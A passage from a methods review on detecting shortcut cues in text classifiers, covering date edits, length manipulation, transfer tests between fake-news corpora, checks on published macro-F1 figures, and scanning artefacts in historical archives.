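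To check this account, Eshuijs and colleagues gave the model a random name but inserted the stored signals for the negative actor along this route. This reproduced a little over half of the name's effect on positive reviews and about two thirds of its effect on negative ones, so the route is important but doesn't account for the whole effect. Switching off the heads reduced the average drop in accuracy caused by a conflicting name from 30 points to 6, although the drop for negative reviews was still 11 points. Accuracy on the original reviews changed by less than a point.

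Nobody has shown that the same approach works for a decade classifier. Eshuijs and colleagues studied only names, and they chose a model in which each token receives information only from earlier ones. This makes signals easier to trace than in BERT, which passes information in both directions. The approach may suit written years better than length, because a year occupies particular tokens, as a name does, while length is a property of the whole text.

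### False dates in questions to language models

Two studies have edited dates while leaving the model unchanged. Their methods can be applied to the New York Times classifier, but their results can't, because both studies used prompted large language models rather than fine-tuned classifiers.

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) examined whether such models can fairly "forecast" past economic data. A model trained in 2025 may use what it learned about the years after 2008, even if the prompt forbids it. They gave three open models (Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1) the US interest rate, growth and inflation at 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, and asked for forecasts a year ahead. A second version of each prompt kept the same statistics but gave the current date as February 2030.

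One test instructed the models to ignore all information from three years before the real date onward. If they followed this instruction, changing the date should not change their forecasts. The other test allowed information up to the real date, so a difference could also come from legitimate background information about that period. Eliseev and Seleznev collected 100 forecasts for each version and compared the two distributions. All three models failed both tests for all three economic measures.

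The differences were largest around the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Given statistics from November 2008, the models mostly forecast a recession when the prompt had the real date, but focused more on inflation when the date was in 2030. Kimi-K2 often mentioned historical events despite instructions to ignore them. DeepSeek usually gave reasons based only on the statistics, but its forecasts also changed with the date. A model's explanation is therefore a poor substitute for editing the date and measuring the result.

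The models might have reacted to an unfamiliar year, so Eliseev and Seleznev also compared forecasts for different future dates. These forecasts mostly differed much less. The comparison also showed that some of Qwen3's growth forecasts depended on the month, so changing May 2005 to February 2030 altered more than the year. Large differences remained when they matched the months. They still treat a failed test as a warning rather than proof, because a model could follow the instruction for one date and not for the other.

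*A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* by Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) edited 3,000 questions based on the New York Times archive, each ending in a year. Without the year, six models lost between 40% and 49% of the answers they had got right, and they did even worse with a wrong year. GPT-4 answered 43% of the original questions correctly. It got 23% right both with and without the year, but only 17% right when the year was off by five and 13% when it was off by one or ten.

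The figures for one-year and ten-year shifts are identical or nearly so for all six models. That would be an odd coincidence, so the table may contain a mistake. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a five-year shift did less harm because some events, such as elections, recur every few years. But a four-year election cycle doesn't fit a five-year shift very well.

A lower score in this test isn't always a fault. The correct answer to "Who was the prime minister of Pakistan in 1992?" changes with the year, so a model that gave the same answer for every year would be ignoring the year. Wallat and colleagues saw a small model do this, naming Nawaz Sharif for 1970, 1992, 1995 and 2010. If the year is removed instead, several answers may be correct. Testers therefore need to decide what a good model should do with the new text before they edit a date.

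### Shifting the years in a newspaper article

For a decade classifier, the natural edit is to shift every year in an article by ten. This keeps the intervals between the years and leaves no gaps in the text. The researcher also has to shift expressions such as "the '80s", or the article will contradict itself. The researcher then counts how many predictions move one decade in the same direction as the edit.

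It is worth shifting the years both ways, because the results can show how the classifier uses them:

| What the classifier does with the latest year | Years moved ten later | Years moved ten earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | No change | No change |
| Treats it as the publication date | One decade later | One decade earlier |
| Treats it as the earliest possible date | Later, if the new year rules out the old prediction | Little change |

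If BERT places an article in the 1980s and the article mentions 1988, changing that year to 1998 rules out the 1980s, unless the article is a forecast. Changing it to 1978 leaves the 1980s possible, and the names and events still suggest that decade. A classifier whose predictions move later and earlier equally often after these edits is probably treating years as publication dates. Articles labelled 2010s can't move later and those labelled 1960s can't move earlier, so the count for each direction should exclude the articles that can't move that way.

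The baseball reminiscence that BERT wrongly placed in the 1980s would be a good first text to edit. If changing 1988 to 1998 moves the prediction to the 1990s, the year contributed to the error. If it doesn't, one can replace Tony La Russa with a manager from another decade, and then change both the year and the name, since either cue alone may be enough to keep the prediction in the 1980s.

Articles with shifted years are often incoherent. An article about Soviet troop levels in 2000 describes a country that no longer existed, and the student protests at Columbia did not happen in 1978. A classifier may react to the contradiction, or may give the names more weight than the year. A useful control is to move years within their own decade, for example from 1988 to 1983. This also makes the article false and changes the same number of tokens, but the new year still points to the 1980s.

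Suppose 1,000 articles mention a year, and moving the years ten later shifts 180 predictions one decade later and 20 one decade earlier. The control shifts 25 later and 22 earlier. The net movement is (180 − 20) − (25 − 22) = 157 articles, or 15.7%. Many other predictions may have moved without changing label, so one should also calculate the average predicted decade for each article,

*m* = Σ *k* × p(*k*)

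where *k* numbers the decades from 1 to 6 and p(*k*) is the probability of each. If *m* rises by 0.4 on average and by 0.02 in the control, the predictions move about 0.38 decades for every decade that the years move. Since this describes only articles with years in them, the share of such articles belongs next to the result.

### Lengthening and trimming an article

Length is harder to edit because adding or removing words also changes content. To test whether the classifier assigns short articles to the 1960s, one could take a 165-word article from the 1970s and make two more versions. One keeps only the first 35 words, and the other adds neutral filler to those 35 words to bring the length back to 165.

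Suppose the classifier assigns the 1960s a probability of 0.02 for the full article, 0.30 for the short version and 0.12 for the padded one. The short and padded versions contain the same evidence from the article, so the difference of 0.18 between them must come from length or from the filler. The remaining difference of 0.10, between the padded version and the full article, comes from the lost text and the filler. If the classifier uses length, the opposite edit, padding a 35-word article from the 1960s to 165 words, should lower the probability of the 1960s.

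Any filler used to lengthen an article can itself affect the predicted date. Sentences from other articles contain their own date clues, and bland modern sentences may suggest a recent decade. Repeating the article's own words adds no new facts, but it makes the text unusual, because few newspaper articles repeat themselves. Testing several fillers shows how much the choice matters. Replacing part of an article with the same filler, while keeping its length constant, serves as a control. If that moves the prediction as much as padding does, the filler is responsible, not the added length. All versions must also fit within the model's input limit.

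## Testing on text from another source

In a transfer test, researchers train a classifier on one corpus and run it on another without further training. This can expose reliance on cues that nobody has thought of, which ablations and edits cannot test. If different people collected the second corpus from different publishers and processed it with different software, many accidental cues in the training data will be missing from it or will point to the wrong class. A classifier that depends on those cues will do worse there. The reversed test sets described earlier came from the same corpus as the training data, so they could only expose reliance on length, the cue their makers had chosen.

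### An Urdu classifier that called almost everything fake

In July 2026, Haroon ran transfer tests in both directions between three pairs of corpora. Two pairs contain news labelled real or fake, in Urdu and in English, and the third contains online posts labelled for irony or sarcasm. The model was XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT. The scores are the macro-F1 figures as published:

| Training corpus | Average words per class | Score on its own test texts | Score on the other corpus in the pair |
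|---|---|---|---|
| Ax-to-Grind (Urdu) | Fake 117, real 35 | 0.929 | 0.005 |
| Notri-Fact (Urdu) | Fake about 170, real about 160 | 0.954 | 0.771 |
| WELFake (English) | Fake 893, real 679 | 0.986 | 0.006 |
| ISOT (English) | Fake 429, real 395 | 1.000 | 0.251 |
| TweetEval (tweets) | Ironic 13.8, other 13.7 | 0.688 | 0.004 |
| Sarcasm Corpus V2 (forum posts) | Sarcastic 42, other 56 | 0.788 | 0.642 |

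The model trained on Ax-to-Grind labelled 13,350 of the 13,388 Notri-Fact articles fake, or 99.7%, although half of them are real.

Haroon attributes this to article length. In Ax-to-Grind, fake articles are on average 3.4 times as long as real ones, so a model can do well by labeling long texts fake. Both real and fake articles in Notri-Fact are longer on average than the fake ones in Ax-to-Grind, so that rule would label nearly all of them fake. Notri-Fact's two classes are similar in length, which would push a model trained on it to learn from the wording, and some of what it learned also worked on Ax-to-Grind.

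### A macro-F1 below the possible minimum

The score of 0.005 can't be a macro-F1. The paper doesn't report how many of the 38 articles labelled real were real, but 17 fits both the published accuracy of 50.1% and the published score. With 17 correct, the scores would be:

F1 for real = 2 × 17 / (6,677 + 38) = 0.005

F1 for fake = 2 × 6,690 / (6,711 + 13,350) = 0.667

macro-F1 = (0.005 + 0.667) / 2 = 0.336

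The published figure therefore matches the F1 for the real class alone. The macro-F1 would be between 0.33 and 0.34 no matter how many of the 38 were correct.

With two classes, there is a quick check for such errors:

macro-F1 ≥ accuracy / (1 + accuracy)

A classifier reaches this minimum when all its correct answers belong to one class. At 50% accuracy, the minimum is 0.33. The scores of 0.004, 0.006 and 0.251 in the table have published accuracies of about 50%, so they are impossible too.

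The mistake affects the argument as well as the table. Haroon writes that an ordinary failure to generalise would score about 0.50, and that a score as extreme as 0.005 is possible only if the model has learned a single rule unrelated to meaning. But any classifier that gives nearly the same answer every time, for whatever reason, scores about 0.33 on balanced classes. The evidence of a collapse is the 99.7%, which doesn't identify the cause.

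### Whether length caused the collapse

Haroon also retrained the model on Ax-to-Grind with every article cut to at most 50 words. It scored 0.922 on equally short test articles, compared with 0.929 before. The real articles average 35 words, so they probably remained shorter than the fake ones. The paper doesn't report how many fake articles exceed 50 words, so it's unclear how much of the difference remained. Half of the articles in Ax-to-Grind have no more than 39 tokens, or roughly 30 words, while 5% have at least 545 tokens. A minority of very long articles may therefore account for much of the gap in average length between real and fake articles.

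More importantly, Haroon never ran the capped model on Notri-Fact. If it had classified Notri-Fact articles cut to 50 words reasonably well, that would have been good evidence that length caused the collapse. If it had still called nearly all of them fake, the cause was probably something else.

The two corpora also contain different kinds of text. *Detection of Human and Machine-Authored Fake News in Urdu* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ax-to-Grind as a collection of headlines, whereas each Notri-Fact text joins a headline to the body of its article. According to *Ax-to-Grind Urdu* (Harris, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the true items in Ax-to-Grind came from the websites of newspapers and news channels, and the fake ones came from other websites, crowdsourcing and the captions of fake pictures and videos.

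A model could therefore have learned that newspaper headlines are real and everything else is fake. That rule would also label whole Notri-Fact articles as fake, but because of their style, not their length. One could separate the two explanations by giving the original model only the headline of each Notri-Fact article, then an equally short passage from its body. If the model labels many of both as real, length was probably responsible. If it labels only the headlines as real, style is the better explanation.

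The other pairs don't support a general explanation based on length. Ironic and non-ironic tweets in TweetEval have almost the same average length, so length could hardly help a model tell them apart in training. Haroon points out that forum posts are about 3.5 times as long as tweets. That gap might confuse a model, but the model couldn't have learned from TweetEval that long posts are sarcastic. It is also unclear whether this test was finished. The results section describes several runs that consistently collapsed, but according to two later passages, a technical error kept the test from finishing.

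Haroon calls Sarcasm Corpus V2 length-balanced, but its sarcastic posts are about a quarter shorter than the others. The model trained on it still transferred fairly well, which makes it a partial counterexample. In WELFake, the fake articles are longer, but the model received at most 256 tokens of each text, and the average article has 1,127. Most articles in both classes probably filled that window, which would have hidden most of the length difference. Length is a plausible cause of the Urdu collapse, but none of these experiments isolates its effect.

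### Publisher style

All the real articles in ISOT come from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones come from websites that fact-checkers had flagged, so a classifier can score perfectly by recognising Reuters articles. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found the agency's name in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones.

Deleting the agency's name barely helps. A simple word-based classifier had an F1 of 0.994 for the fake class on the original texts. After Verma removed the agency's name, the opening place lines and thousands of duplicate articles, it still scored 0.981. Deleting the 1,000 most influential words lowered the score only to 0.926. Those words included "said" and the names of weekdays, typical of agency reports, and "video" and "getty", typical of web pages with picture credits. The sources differ in their whole style of writing, so deleting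 a list of words can't remove the cue.

Verma then trained on some of the corpus's subject categories and tested on others. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had an F1 of 0.9995 on held-out articles from the training categories and 0.259 on articles from the new categories. It labelled about 80% of the new articles fake, when 12% were. It still tended to score fake articles above real ones, with an AUC of 0.965 (0.5 is chance), and a better cut-off would have raised its F1 to 0.80.

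The Urdu model might likewise have ranked Notri-Fact articles usefully while scoring nearly all of them on the fake side of the cut-off. Haroon reports only the labels, so readers can't tell whether it did. Reports of transfer tests should include a measure of ranking, such as the AUC, as well as accuracy.

Testing on later articles from the same sources did not reveal the problem. When Verma trained DistilBERT on older ISOT articles and tested it on newer ones, its F1 was 0.992. The publishers' habits had hardly changed, so the cue still predicted the label.

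Tests on other corpora do reveal it. In *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026) trained BERT on ISOT and tested it on two other English collections. On one, called Kaggle after the website that hosted it, accuracy was 54.8% and macro-F1 was 0.354, the lowest possible at that accuracy, so the model must have given nearly every article the same label. On the other, FakeNewsNet, accuracy was 28.5%. Only a quarter of its articles are fake, so the model must have labelled most of the real ones fake, as one would expect if it had learned to label only Reuters articles as real.

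### Checking the labels first

Publisher style doesn't explain why the model trained on WELFake failed on ISOT. *WELFake dataset for fake news detection in text data* lists Reuters as one of the four collections merged into WELFake, so a model trained on it should have an advantage on ISOT. Models trained on other collections did well on ISOT. In tests by Kishi and colleagues, BERT had a macro-F1 of 0.816 on ISOT after training on Kaggle, and 0.961 after training on a large collection labelled by publisher.

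Swapped labels are a possible explanation. WELFake's page gives 37,106 fake and 35,028 real articles. After removing duplicates and empty entries, Haroon had 34,791 fake and 28,330 real, a loss of 2,315 fake and 6,698 real. In ISOT, Verma found that nearly all the duplicates were fake (6,026, compared with 225 real). If the WELFake labels were swapped, the losses would be 8,776 fake and 237 real, which is much closer to the ISOT pattern. The swap could be in the published file itself, since the page gives the same number codes for the labels as Haroon does.

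If the labels were swapped, a model that separated ISOT's classes almost perfectly would get almost every answer wrong, and its true macro-F1 could well be 0.006. The published accuracy of 50.0% contradicts this, but the accuracy and the macro-F1 can't both be right. The evidence for swapped labels is circumstantial, so it is worth reading a few articles next to their labels before any transfer test, which would settle whether they are swapped.

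Notri-Fact has a similar discrepancy. Haroon counts 6,711 fake and 6,677 real articles, while *Unified Large Language Models for Misinformation Detection in Low-Resource Linguistic Settings* (2025) reverses the two counts. Reversed labels can't explain the Urdu collapse, because a model that calls everything fake is right about half the time under either coding. When testing in the other direction, opposite codes would turn an accuracy of 77% into 23%, so the 77% suggests that Haroon's two Urdu corpora use the same coding.

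### Traces of scanning and editing

In document dating, the archive can be as strong a cue as the publisher. Gunasekaran and colleagues deleted the archive notice from their New York Times texts but didn't restore the full stops missing from many articles from around the 1960s. Neither removing years nor truncating the articles restores them. A baseline classifier given only the number of full stops per 100 words would show how well this cue predicts the decade.

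Researchers who train language models only on historical text have found many more such traces, because a single modern phrase can spoil their data. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, removed library ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and donors' notes from scanned books. They mention an earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that still produced "Digitized by Google". If a library owns mostly books from one century, a classifier can use its stamp to estimate a book's age. Luo and colleagues also deleted book prices and publishers' addresses from title pages. An archivist might want to keep those, since they can be genuine evidence of a book's date.

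Old texts also contain the work of later editors. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model trained on Chinese books written before 1840. Liu removed passages with signs of later origin, such as the names of later emperors' reigns or modern publishers. Searching again for the same signs found almost nothing, but Liu points out that this only confirms that the removal rules ran. A search for signs that the rules did not cover found 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in one medical classic, and closing notes from 1914 and 1921 in two other books. Twentieth-century editors had also added modern punctuation to all the texts.

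An editorial trace helps a classifier only if it is more common in some classes than in others. For example, modern punctuation would help distinguish one century from another if it appeared only in the older books, but not if it appeared in every book.

Researchers can use a date classifier to evaluate other texts before anyone knows which features it relies on. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, trained RoBERTa to predict publication dates and used it to judge imitations of prose from 1905 to 1914. When GPT-4o continued passages from that period, the predicted dates clustered in the twenty-first century. After fine-tuning on about 2,000 period passages, the smaller GPT-4o-mini produced text whose predicted dates closely matched those of genuine passages.

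Human readers were better than the date predictor at telling generated text from period text. In a separate test, experts saw four answers to a question and had to pick the one from a period source. They chose the genuine passage 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time. Underwood and colleagues write that their date predictor "probably uses coarse stylistic evidence". A predicted date of 1910 is therefore weak evidence that a text reflects the knowledge and attitudes of 1910.

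### Failures and successes that mislead

A transfer test changes everything that differs between two corpora, including things that should affect the classifier's answer. FakeNewsNet is mostly about entertainment, while ISOT is mostly about politics, so a model trained on ISOT may fail on FakeNewsNet partly because its training data included few articles about celebrities. Verma also tested ISOT models on LIAR, a set of short political claims, where they ranked true and false claims little better than chance. But the average ISOT article has 415 words and the average LIAR claim has 18, and Verma acknowledges that the source and the type of text changed together.

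Labels can differ in meaning as well as in coding. Some collections label each article, and others give every article the label of its publisher. Liu dates a book by when its author wrote it, regardless of when it was printed, while a newspaper archive uses the date of publication. A classifier trained on one definition may give a sensible answer that counts as an error under the other. Automatic labels can also be wrong. An early version of Liu's collection assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty because of his surname.

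A good transfer score is ambiguous too, because the second corpus may contain the same shortcut. In UFN2023, another Urdu collection, Ali and colleagues report an average of 106 words for fake items and 34 for real ones, after removing common words. A model that had learned from Ax-to-Grind to label long texts fake could do well there without learning anything about truth. In Bend the Truth, a third collection, the fake articles are shorter than the real ones (134 words against 198), so the same rule would tend to fail.

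Length may partly explain even Haroon's successful Urdu result. Fake articles are slightly longer than real ones in Notri-Fact, and a model that learned a weak tendency to label long texts fake would score better on Ax-to-Grind because of it.

*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) reports the same problem in question answering, where datasets that researchers had used as outside tests contained the same kinds of shortcut as the training data. Some of these datasets were much better than others at revealing a model's reliance on shortcuts. Transfer scores also depend on how easy the second corpus is. The BERT model that Kishi and colleagues trained on Kaggle had a macro-F1 of 0.631 on Kaggle's own test articles and 0.816 on ISOT.

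It helps to choose a second corpus in which the suspected cue is absent or reversed, and to run the cue-only baseline on both corpora. If the baseline also scores well on the second corpus, a good score for the full model there is only weak evidence that it uses content. Training a model on part of the second corpus gives a rough idea of how hard the task is there.

The New York Times classifier could be tested on another newspaper from the same six decades, ideally one whose archive holds full articles from the 1960s. But a drop in accuracy could then come from differences in local names and subjects as well as from shortcuts that no longer work.

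A more controlled test would use the same newspaper. According to the archive notice that Gunasekaran and colleagues deleted, subscribers can view the original articles in TimesMachine, the newspaper's collection of page scans. Someone could transcribe a few hundred articles from the 1960s in full, with their punctuation, and run the original classifier on them. The transcriptions would have the same events, names and decade as the archive's versions, but different lengths and scanning errors. If recall for the 1960s fell far below 93.67%, the classifier must have relied on the form in which the archive supplied the articles. Cutting the transcriptions to the length of the archive's versions would then show how much of the fall was due to length.
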